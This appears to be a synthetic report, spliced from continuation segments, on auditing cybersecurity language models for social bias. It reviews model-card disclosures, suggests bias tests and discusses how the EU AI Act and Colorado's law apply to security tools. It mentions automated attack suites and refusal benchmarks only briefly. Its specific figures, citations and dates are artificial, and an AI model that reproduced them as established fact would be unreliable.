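An auditor also needs to decide in advance what result would count as unbiased. Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative to some reference, such as equal treatment, real-world statistics or the training data. If CySecBERT linked "Russian" with "attacker" exactly as often as its training text does, it would be unbiased relative to that text but may still be heavily biased relative to equal treatment of Russian and Danish contractors. Equal treatment is the better reference for a tool that scores individual people.

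### Sentences without gendered words

Belem and colleagues tested 28 general models to see whether bias comes only from stereotyped words, in which case neutral technical sentences would be safe. They used the measure described above to find words that appear about equally often near "he" and "she", and had ChatGPT write sentences around them. They also removed sentences with strongly gendered words from two older tests. They compared the probabilities of the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence, and counted a model as fair on that sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

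The models were fair on only 9 to 41 per cent of the sentences. Between "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". A stricter limit on gendered words made little difference, so the leftover traces of gender in the vocabulary are probably not the main cause of the bias.

Some of this may be a general preference for one pronoun. Unlike the score used on the hospital model, the test does not correct for the baseline probabilities of "he" and "she", so a model that prefers "he" everywhere would fail on every sentence. That preference is less worrying than a link between women and incompetence, but it can still cause mistakes. For example, a model summarising an incident might call an unnamed administrator "he", and an investigator might then start looking for a man.

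The result suggests that the neutral wording of an alert won't prevent a model from treating men and women differently. It doesn't show that manuals or vulnerability records make a model biased, because the sentences weren't security text and each one mentioned a person.

### Gender and technical roles

In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, Treude and Hata (2023) looked at how a translation system assigns gender to software work. They wrote 56 sentences such as "As a software engineer, she fixes bugs" and used DeepL to translate them into Finnish and back into English. Finnish has one word for both "he" and "she", so DeepL had to choose a pronoun when translating back. Its choice depended on the surrounding sentences, so they repeated the test 100 times with the sentences in a different order.

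| Task | Translations with "he" |
|---|---|
| Elicits requirements (finds out what customers need) | 6% |
| Asks coworkers | 52% |
| Fixes bugs | 82% |
| Helps others | 91% |
| Tests | 100% |

All the original sentences used "she", but only four of the 5,600 translations did. Most of the rest used "he", and about a fifth used "he or she" or "he/she". For eliciting requirements, DeepL nearly always used a neutral form and never "she", so the 6 per cent for that task doesn't mean that DeepL associated it with women.

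The order of the sentences had a large effect. When Treude and Hata translated a single sentence, the result was always "he", so testing the tasks one at a time would have shown no difference between them. The wording also mattered, since "classifies requirements" became "he" in 88 per cent of translations. Treude and Hata speculate that eliciting requirements may involve talking to customers, while classifying them need not.

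The list contains only general software tasks, so a researcher could repeat the test with security tasks such as "triages alerts", "analyses malware" and "runs the awareness training", giving CySecBERT and BERT the same sentences with the pronoun hidden. If CySecBERT linked malware analysis with men more strongly than BERT did, security text would be a likely cause. This bias would do little harm in a tool that sorts vulnerability records, but more in one that recommends staff for an incident team or judges whether an employee had the skills to carry out an attack.

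The closest work on security itself is *Applying Prompt-Based Mitigation of Gender-Role Bias in Large Language Models for Security* (Stein, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025), a six-page paper from an IEEE conference on network security. It concerns reducing gender-role bias through the wording of prompts, which a company can change without retraining the model. Evidence from other fields is discouraging. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two such techniques on hiring decisions and found them ineffective, and Sivakumar and colleagues found that no prompt they tried worked consistently. A company that adds "ignore the employee's gender" to its prompt should therefore run the same matched alerts before and after the change, including some with details that ought to raise the priority.

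## What security models disclose about bias, and why few are tested

Outside researchers could repeat much of the hospital audit on a public security model, but as of 6 December 2026 nobody appears to have published such an audit. A search of the preprint server arXiv that day, limited to papers posted since June 2025, found none. One of the closest results, an experiment by Gupta and colleagues on code written for different developers, used only general models. The search could have missed audits in journals or on company websites, and some companies may test their models without publishing the results. The best public evidence of what developers check is therefore the paper introducing a model, along with its model card, which states the model's uses, training data, tests and limits.

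### Eight security models compared

*Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* describes CyBERTuned, an encoder that Jang, Cui and colleagues trained on security articles, research abstracts and vulnerability records. *Primus* describes a version of Llama 3.1-8B that Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) trained further at the security company Trend Micro. *SecureBERT+*, a Hugging Face page by SecureBERT's first author (ehsanaghaei), describes SecureBERT+ as SecureBERT retrained on five times as much text. The table compares what the developers of these three models and five others have published.

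| Model | Is social bias mentioned? | Is it measured? | Safety test | Who is told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBERT | In general terms, since late 2025 | No | None reported | Security professionals |
| SecureBERT+ | In general terms | No | None reported | Users, with security professionals |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | Partly, as over-represented threat actors and organisations | No | None reported | Users |
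| CySecBERT | Yes | No | None reported | Users |
| CyBERTuned | No | No | None reported | Nobody |
| Primus | In general terms | No, apart from a general test in four languages | Garak and XSTest | Users |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Yes, as geographic and cultural bias | No | HarmBench | The organisation using it |
| Antares-350M | No | No | None, with a reason given | The organisation using it |

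The missing safety tests matter less for the first five models because they are encoders, so nobody can ask them to write malware or a phishing email. But encoders are the easiest models to test for association bias.

A "bias" heading in a model card is weak evidence that the developer considered social bias. Cisco AI's *Model Card for cisco-ai/SecureBERT2.0-base* has a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", a heading from Hugging Face's standard template. Cisco AI's *Model Card for CiscoAI/SecureBERT2.0-code-vuln-detection* has the same heading, but the first item under it is that the model may rely too much on syntactic patterns in code. A count of model cards with a bias section would include both.

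The template also has a heading called "Factors", where developers list the subgroups or subject areas across which they compare results. For SecureBERT 2.0, Cisco listed nouns, verbs and pieces of code there, although the heading could also cover a comparison between, say, Nigerian and Danish names.

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research on bias, reports a related weakness in its subtitle: narrow ideas of bias, centred on gender, and a gap between academia and industry. A security company that borrowed a ready-made test from this research might therefore learn something about gender bias in its model but little about bias involving nationality or religion, which is probably more important in threat intelligence.

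Trend Micro came closest to comparing groups. Its model card for *Primus* gives scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in four languages: 67.4 per cent in English, 58.1 in French, 56.7 in German and 47.9 in Japanese. The gap between English and Japanese was 19.5 points, compared with 18.9 for the Llama model Primus was built from, so nearly all of it came from Llama. The scores are useful to buyers in Japan, but the questions are not about security, and translation errors could account for part of the gap.

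Trend Micro also ran Garak, a collection of automated attacks on language models. Yu and colleagues report no significant differences between Primus and Llama, though individual scores on the model card moved in both directions. Garak normally reports the share of attempts that a model resists, but Trend Micro doesn't specify whether these scores do. If they do, resistance to requests for malware rose from 14 to 29 per cent, while resistance to prompts meant to draw out toxic text fell from 90.0 to 85.4 per cent. Without the number of prompts, nobody can tell whether that fall is due to chance. Trend Micro also doesn't break the toxicity score down by whom the replies insult, so it doesn't show whether one group gets more of the abuse.

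### Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a bias warning without a number

Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Foundation-Sec-8B, in August 2025. On the model's Hugging Face card, Cisco's Foundation AI team warns that "Geographic and cultural biases in security approaches may be present". The card does not specify which regions or cultures the team meant, how large the bias might be, or how to detect it.

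The warning is plausible. A clinic in Nairobi that asks what to do about ransomware might be told to call the FBI, or to buy a service that no company sells in Kenya. Cisco could have checked for this by asking the same question on behalf of clinics in twenty countries and having local incident responders mark the answers. A buyer would learn far more from a result such as "advice was unusable in 2 of 20 countries" than from the existing warning.

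The same card gives safety results to two decimal places from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests scored by the share that a model refuses or answers safely. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers used 400 requests and also tested the model together with LlamaGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and answers. fdtn-ai's *Foundation Sec 8B Reasoning*, the card for a successor released in January 2026, gives new HarmBench scores but repeats the bias warning word for word, again without measuring bias.

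| HarmBench score | Card of August 2025 | Card of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.43% | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec | 91.98% | 93.00% |
| Foundation-Sec with LlamaGuard | 99.25% | 98.25% |

The same Llama model's score differs by almost ten points between the two cards. Cisco does not explain the difference on either card, so the second decimal place means very little. The improvement over Llama is still large on both cards.

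A high HarmBench score is not evidence of equal treatment. A model that refused every harmful request would score 100 per cent even if it ranked incident reports from Nigerian employees below identical reports from Danish ones. Refusals can also be unequal, as when DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, but an overall refusal rate for harmful requests can't show such differences.

Weerawardhena and colleagues acknowledge some limits, writing that the model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning and may produce toxic or biased text. They also had it play 50 characters from a published role-playing test, and it scored 5.0 out of 5 for avoiding toxic replies. The score is reassuring about abuse, but it is an average over all the characters, and a model that avoids toxic replies can still give one of them worse help.

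The missing bias measurement matters more because Cisco recommends the model for alert triage and for classifying emails and the contents of leaked files, all of which involve text by or about people. In the model card, Cisco rules out security decisions without human review and advises organisations to monitor and audit high-risk applications. But the card contains no method or baseline for auditing bias, so an organisation that follows the advice has to establish both itself.

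### How SecureBERT's card changed

For about three years, ehsanaghaei's Hugging Face card for *SecureBERT* had no warning about the model's limits. The first version was 494 bytes, room for perhaps 80 words. By 30 June 2025 the card had grown to 4,796 bytes. Most of the new material was example code, along with statements that the model beat RoBERTa and others on security text. A copy from 13 September 2025 still had no section on limitations.

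On 1 November 2025 the file was 5.7 kB and included a section called "Limitations & Risks". The user ehsanaghaei had last updated it about seven hours earlier. The section must have appeared between mid-September and 1 November, most likely in that last update. The new version also points readers to SecureBERT 2.0 as the model's replacement, so the developers added the warnings at about the time they were moving users to the newer model.

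The section uses "bias" in two ways. "Domain-Specific Bias" means that the model may do badly on text that isn't about security. The other item is that the training data may contain "biased representations of cybersecurity threats and behaviors". That could include frequently portraying Russians as attackers, though the card has no examples and does not mention groups of people.

A late warning helps, but it may not reach the people who need it. Cisco describes SecureBERT as an invaluable tool for experts at some of the world's top agencies, universities and labs. A team that saved the model in 2023 and built a report classifier on it has no reason to look at the model card again, and its software will keep running even if the card changes.

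### Explanations for the missing audits

The CySecBERT paper is the only one in the table that states outright that it did not analyse social bias. The others either mention social bias without measuring it or don't mention it at all. Nobody seems to have surveyed the developers about their reasons, so most explanations for the missing audits are inferences, though some are much better supported than others.

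The best-supported explanation is that developers measure what their field rewards. Weerawardhena and colleagues observe that most security benchmarks test knowledge recall. They tested their own model on 13 benchmarks, six on security and seven on general abilities, none of which measures social bias. A developer whose model scores higher on these benchmarks can call it the best in its class, but security has no standard bias score on which developers can compete.

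Developers do examine their data when a problem threatens those scores. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several training sets for leaked test questions and found 83 per cent of one security test in the reasoning data that Yu and colleagues had published. Yu and colleagues had disclosed this and left that test out when they evaluated their own reasoning model. Jang and colleagues noticed that ordinary RoBERTa did about as well as some security models at recognising tweets about threats, and concluded that the field needs harder tests. They could also have asked whether the models miss warnings from some authors more than others. These examples show that developers prioritise accuracy, but it is still an inference that this priority explains the missing bias tests.

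Some developers may believe that security text is neutral. None of the eight model papers or cards makes that claim, so the evidence is indirect. The Antares-350M card mentions only biases concerning security literature, known attack patterns, types of flaw and programming languages. The belief would be wrong for at least some models. Trend Micro's experts gathered part of their text from underground forums. To find more text, Yu and colleagues used a classifier to pick web pages, and checked it by having GPT-4o judge samples of 50 at each level of the classifier's score. In some of the higher-scoring samples, GPT-4o judged only a little over 60 per cent of pages to be about security, so a good part of the corpus may be about other subjects. Even code is not always neutral. Gupta and colleagues review earlier studies in which code written by language models reflected biases about ethnicity,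 age, gender and employment status.

Another explanation is that developers can't foresee how people will use a model, and there is good evidence that developers believe this. CySecBERT's makers left the question of bias to users partly for this reason. Yu and colleagues go further, making users solely responsible for whatever Primus generates and recommending it for research only. But Cisco's card for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct lists more than a dozen example uses, including sorting emails. A developer who can write such a list can test the model on two or three of those uses, even if others remain unknown.

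Users may assume that someone tested the underlying model. This is an inference, since no study appears to have asked them. The reports make this mistake easy, because Yu and colleagues use Llama as the baseline for safety, and a reader may take "no significant differences" to mean that the results of Llama's own tests still apply. In Cisco's tests, however, Foundation-Sec scored about 20 points higher than Llama on HarmBench on one model card and about 30 points higher on the other, and social bias may also change when refusals change that much.

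Secrecy only partly explains why few security models are tested for social bias. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct partly on proprietary questions and answers, and Antares-350M on a proprietary corpus, so outsiders can't search that text for stereotypes. Axios reports that Cisco offered the two smaller Antares models only to people it had verified as cyber defenders, and held back the largest. A sociologist who studies discrimination might not qualify. But the developers of CySecBERT, CyBERTuned and Primus published training material as well as models, and nobody seems to have audited those either. Secrecy better explains the lack of error-rate audits, which need a company's real alerts and decisions.

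Lastly, audits take time and skill, and resources do constrain developers. Yu and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from training anything larger than an eight-billion-weight model. But none of the developers cites a lack of resources as a reason for skipping a bias test, and their other experiments suggest that computing power was not the obstacle. To see what CyBERTuned's trial versions had learned, Jang and colleagues hid 226 security terms wherever they appeared in a set of texts, 77,983 times in all, and counted how often each model restored them. Aghaei and colleagues tested SecureBERT 2.0 the same way, hiding a noun in each of 12,721 sentences. A bias test that hides the names of nationalities would use the same kind of program.

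A small bias test of a model that writes text also takes little compute. Weerawardhena and colleagues ran each security benchmark ten times, which meant 25,000 answers for one benchmark of 2,500 questions. Giving the model 500 incident reports, each in four versions with different nationalities, would take 2,000 answers.

Skilled labour is a more convincing obstacle than computing power. Somebody has to write realistic sentences, know which stereotypes matter in Lagos or Warsaw, and judge whether a difference is justified. The security teams that use these models may need months to label reports and compare errors, so they have a much stronger case that testing takes too many resources than the companies that build the models do.

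### When a bias audit is due

Skipping a full bias audit is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to extract software names and versions, such as "Apache Tomcat 9.0.31", from vulnerability records. The records rarely mention people, the output is easy to check against the original, and a mistake affects everyone who relies on that server. A specialist would probably protect more patients by spending three months finding versions the model misses than by spending them on the audit.

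Cisco makes a similar argument about safety testing in fdtn-ai's *antares 350m*. The model searches a code repository with up to 15 commands and returns a list of files that may contain a given type of flaw. Cisco did not run HarmBench on it because HarmBench tests how a chatbot refuses requests in conversation, and Antares is not meant for conversation. Instead, the company recommends running it in an isolated environment with human review. This is a documented and sensible reason for omitting a test that doesn't fit the model's use, and other developers could give similar reasons for omitting a bias audit.

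The reasoning would not justify skipping every check. Antares finds files partly by searching for words, so it could do worse on code with Spanish identifiers, where a search for "password" misses "contraseña". A developer could test this in an afternoon by translating the identifiers in a few repositories and running the model again. If it found the same files, there would be little reason to test further.

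Whatever the law requires, a team could decide how much testing a system needs by asking two questions about its use: does the system read text written by or about people, and could a mistake harm someone who is unlikely to notice it or get it corrected? If both answers are yes, the team should audit the system before it goes live. If only the second answer is yes, the team should at least check whether the system covers some groups' software, languages or attackers worse than others'. If no such harm is likely, a short written explanation is enough.

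| Use | Text by or about people? | Harm that may go unnoticed | Check that is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting software versions | Hardly ever | Unlikely | A written reason for not auditing |
| Ranking software flaws for repair | Hardly ever | Some organisations stay exposed for longer | Compare results for software used in different regions |
| Ranking incident reports | Yes | A victim waits for help | Change only the victim in matched reports |
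| Filtering email | Yes | A message never arrives | Compare false positive rates by language |
| Scoring employees | Yes | An innocent person comes under investigation | A full audit before use, repeated as flags accumulate |

The number of people affected should determine how thorough the audit is. Suppose an email filter handles 20,000 legitimate messages a month from people writing in a second language, and its false positive rate for them is one percentage point higher than for native speakers. It would block 2,400 extra messages a year, which easily justifies several weeks of auditing. At the same rate, a charity that receives 50 such messages a month would expect six extra to be blocked a year. It could reasonably have someone check the quarantine folder every day instead, and ask the vendor for results from larger customers.

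Human review lowers the need for an audit only if the reviewer sees the mistakes. An analyst who checks every flagged email will find some of the false alarms, but one who reads only the top 60 incident reports will never see the activist's report at number 140. In that case the team should also read a random sample from the bottom of the list.

The answers are specific to how a model is used, so they stop applying when the use changes. If the hospital later fine-tunes its version extractor to sort complaints from patients, the old explanation no longer holds, even if the developers haven't changed the model or its card.

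## The EU AI Act and which security tools must be examined for bias

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what they are for. If a company built two tools on CySecBERT, one to label software flaws and one to score job applicants, only the second would have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (roughly, the organisations that develop them and then sell or deploy them) must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

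The high-risk uses that matter most for security are in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and border control. A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider can't avoid high-risk status simply by adding a human reviewer. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

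### What the bias duty requires

Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must represent the people the system will be used on, and do so well enough for the system's purpose.

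Article 10 doesn't limit how much error rates may differ between groups, and it doesn't require the provider to publish the results of its bias examination. Article 13 requires the provider to give customers instructions that state, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups, so a buyer may see figures that the public doesn't. National equality bodies can also obtain a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the market.

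It is less clear how far the duty extends to a model that somebody else trained. A provider that builds a high-risk system on Foundation-Sec-8B can examine its own labelled examples, but not Cisco's training text unless Cisco shares it.

| Tool | Likely to be high-risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability tagger | No | Annex III has no entry for it |
| Phishing filter | No | Its purpose is to protect email, not to judge applicants or staff |
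| Insider-threat scorer | Uncertain | Whether it only protects company property or also evaluates employees |
| Police or border tool that scores people | Yes, unless it is only for national security | Annex III lists profiling by police and risk assessment of travellers |

### Vulnerability taggers and phishing filters

The entry closest to a vulnerability tagger is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a tagger would normally fall outside the entry, even at a power company. A system that detected abnormal behaviour in a power plant and shut down a turbine before it injured someone would be a safety component.

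The European Commission's examples of cybersecurity tools outside Annex III's infrastructure entry include a system that detects suspicious email addresses. A phishing filter could still affect who gets a job by quarantining a genuine application because of the applicant's English. Annex III also covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications, but a general phishing filter isn't intended for that. The Act therefore doesn't require a vendor to check whether its filter flags legitimate emails in Bangla more often than those in English. EU equality law might help an applicant whose ethnic group the filter puts at a disadvantage, but she would first have to find out that it had stopped her email.

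Extra features could change the classification. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that warns only the worker about a possible mistake is not high-risk, so a filter that warns an employee about a dangerous link would not be either. However, the employment entry covers tools that evaluate training results for use in appraisals. It would probably cover a feature that scored employees on how often they clicked on fake phishing emails and sent the scores to their managers for annual appraisals.

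The Act also keeps some biometric security tools out of its high-risk category. Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a laptop. Recital 54 adds that biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection should not count as high-risk.

### Insider-threat scorers

Annex III includes systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of assessing behaviour, which fairly describes software that scores employees by how suspicious their activity looks. But the guidelines exclude systems used exclusively to protect property and company assets, and most vendors of insider-threat software would describe their products that way.

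No example in the draft settles the matter. There is a good argument that the exclusion covers a system like Google's Facade, which gives security analysts a list of suspicious document openings. The argument is much weaker if managers see the scores, or if the scores influence promotions or contract renewals. A harder case is an investigation that starts with a score and ends in dismissal. The employer can say it dismissed the employee because of what the investigators found, but without the score, nobody would have investigated. The exclusion for company assets is in the guidelines, not in Annex III, so a court could interpret the employment entry more broadly.

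If the entry does apply, the provider probably cannot claim an exemption. The Act lets providers exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, behaviour or movements, and an insider-threat score very likely does this. Employers would also have to tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

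Because the provider's stated purpose is so important, a vendor has a reason to market its product only as asset protection. A customer that bought such a product and used it for appraisals would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the Article 10 duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original vendor to help that customer, for instance by explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which may take only one sentence in the product's terms.

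### Police, border and national-security tools

A police tool that scores individuals is the clearest case. Annex III covers the profiling of people by or for law enforcement authorities when they detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. One example in the draft guidelines is a system that analyses online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation. A police force that used DarkBERT to choose which forum members to investigate would be using it for a similar purpose. If it used the model only to find threads about stolen data, without evaluating the people who wrote them, the profiling entry probably wouldn't apply. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

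At the border, Annex III covers systems that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter or has entered a member state. The European Commission gives the example of ranking visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, using nationality and similar information. Splitting a system into parts that are not high-risk on their own does not avoid the rules. In another example, one module calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple set of rules applies those rates to named travellers, which makes the combined system high-risk.

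The policing entry covers private companies only when they act on behalf of the authorities. Under the draft guidelines, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf. By the same reasoning, a threat-intelligence company that profiled suspected hackers for its own reports would not be covered, but it would be if the police had asked for its help with a specific case.

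Article 2(3) exempts systems from the Act if they are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. If an intelligence service scored people with a system built only for that work, the Act would not require anyone to examine the system's data for bias. If a vendor offers one system to both the police and an intelligence service, the vendor must meet the high-risk rules, but the intelligence service has no duties as a user. A commercial product sold to both banks and a defence ministry would not count as exclusively for defence.

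Even when the rules apply, the public will see little of the results. The Act requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database, but police and border systems go in a non-public section.

### When further training creates duties

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. CySecBERT and the other encoders do not generate text, so they fall outside this definition.

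A company that further trains somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the new training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties then cover only the changes it made. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

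A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. For Foundation-Sec-8B, with eight billion weights and 5.1 billion tokens of security text, that gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

The fallback threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², and Cisco's run used less than 1 per cent of that. The main threshold, a third of the original model's compute, is higher still. Meta trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Cisco's model is the same size, so Cisco would have needed about five trillion tokens to reach the main threshold, roughly a thousand times as many as it used.

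Crossing the threshold would not have forced Cisco to test for social bias. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data "where applicable", but it doesn't require them to measure how the model treats different groups. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

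Computing power is also a poor measure of changes in social bias. Choenni and colleagues needed only a few thousand news articles to change a model's associations. A threshold of a third of the original compute may make sense for changes in a model's general abilities, but a company could add a strong association bias while staying far below it.

### The timetable

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. The main dates for security tools are now as follows.

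| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

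The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance were not ready. As of December 2026, no provider has to carry out the Article 10 examination, even for a police tool.

A system already on the market before the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same system. A vendor that launched an insider-threat scorer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private companies for years, even if a court decided that such scorers were high-risk. But security vendors update their products often. Replacing the language model inside a scorer might well count as a significant change, though a vendor could dispute that.

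### Using sensitive data to test for bias

EU data protection law gives extra protection to data on subjects such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. This makes it harder to find out whether, for example, a security tool flags Muslim employees more often than their colleagues. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed requiring only that using the data be "necessary", but Lewis Silkin reports that lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity".

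Consider an employer that wants to compare insider-threat flags by religion. It would have to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job;
- replace names with pseudonyms and restrict who can see the data;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner;
- record why it needed the data.

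The employer has a good argument that it needs real data, because tests on invented employees can't show how many real ones the system flags unfairly. The rule against sharing could be a bigger obstacle, because an independent checker who matched flagged employees with their religions might count as another party. The employer could perhaps hire the checker to process the data only on its behalf, but Article 4a doesn't address that arrangement.

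Many useful comparisons can be made without relying on Article 4a, because gender, age and nationality are not specially protected categories of data and ordinary data protection rules apply to them. First language isn't listed either, although in some cases it could reveal a person's ethnicity.

For tools that are not high-risk, Article 4a gives permission to look for bias but, according to the European Parliament and Council, creates no obligation to do so. A company that sells a phishing filter can still choose not to test it for bias, though it now has less excuse.

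### Colorado and the arguments over exemptions

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, took a different approach by listing technologies that would not normally count as high-risk, including cybersecurity, anti-malware and firewall software and spam filters. A listed tool lost this exemption if, once in use, it made a "consequential decision" about someone or was a substantial factor in one. Such decisions included those that significantly affected a person's employment, housing, insurance or access to health care.

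Colorado's wording would exempt a vulnerability tagger, as the EU Act does in practice. It would cover an insider-threat score that played a substantial part in a dismissal, however the vendor described the product. Colorado's test is therefore harder to avoid through marketing, though a company may not know in advance whether its tool will be covered. A spam filter that blocks a job application is a difficult case, because the employer may never have made a decision about the applicant.

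Colorado later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to give legislators time to revise it. Companies should therefore check the current text before relying on the 2024 exemption.

Supporters of exemptions for security tools have two good arguments. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a vendor that had to repeat a long assessment before every update might leave its customers exposed. Disclosure can also help attackers. If a vendor published how many phishing emails its filter missed in each language, criminals would know which language to use.

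These arguments are strongest for tools that have little to do with people, such as a vulnerability tagger, and much weaker for a system that flags employees for investigation. An employer could install an urgent update immediately and still check every few months whether the system flags some groups more often than others. A vendor could report its false positive rates without revealing how its tool detects attacks.

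Exempting a whole category of tools also removes the most likely reason for anyone to test them for bias. Few developers test voluntarily, and people who don't know that a system wrongly flagged them are unlikely to complain.

A narrower rule could protect secrets without dropping the bias examination. The 2024 Colorado law did not require developers to disclose trade secrets or information that would create a security risk for them. Lawmakers could adopt a similar protection and still require developers to give test results to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then see a phishing filter's missed attacks and false alarms for each language, while the public saw only the false alarms.
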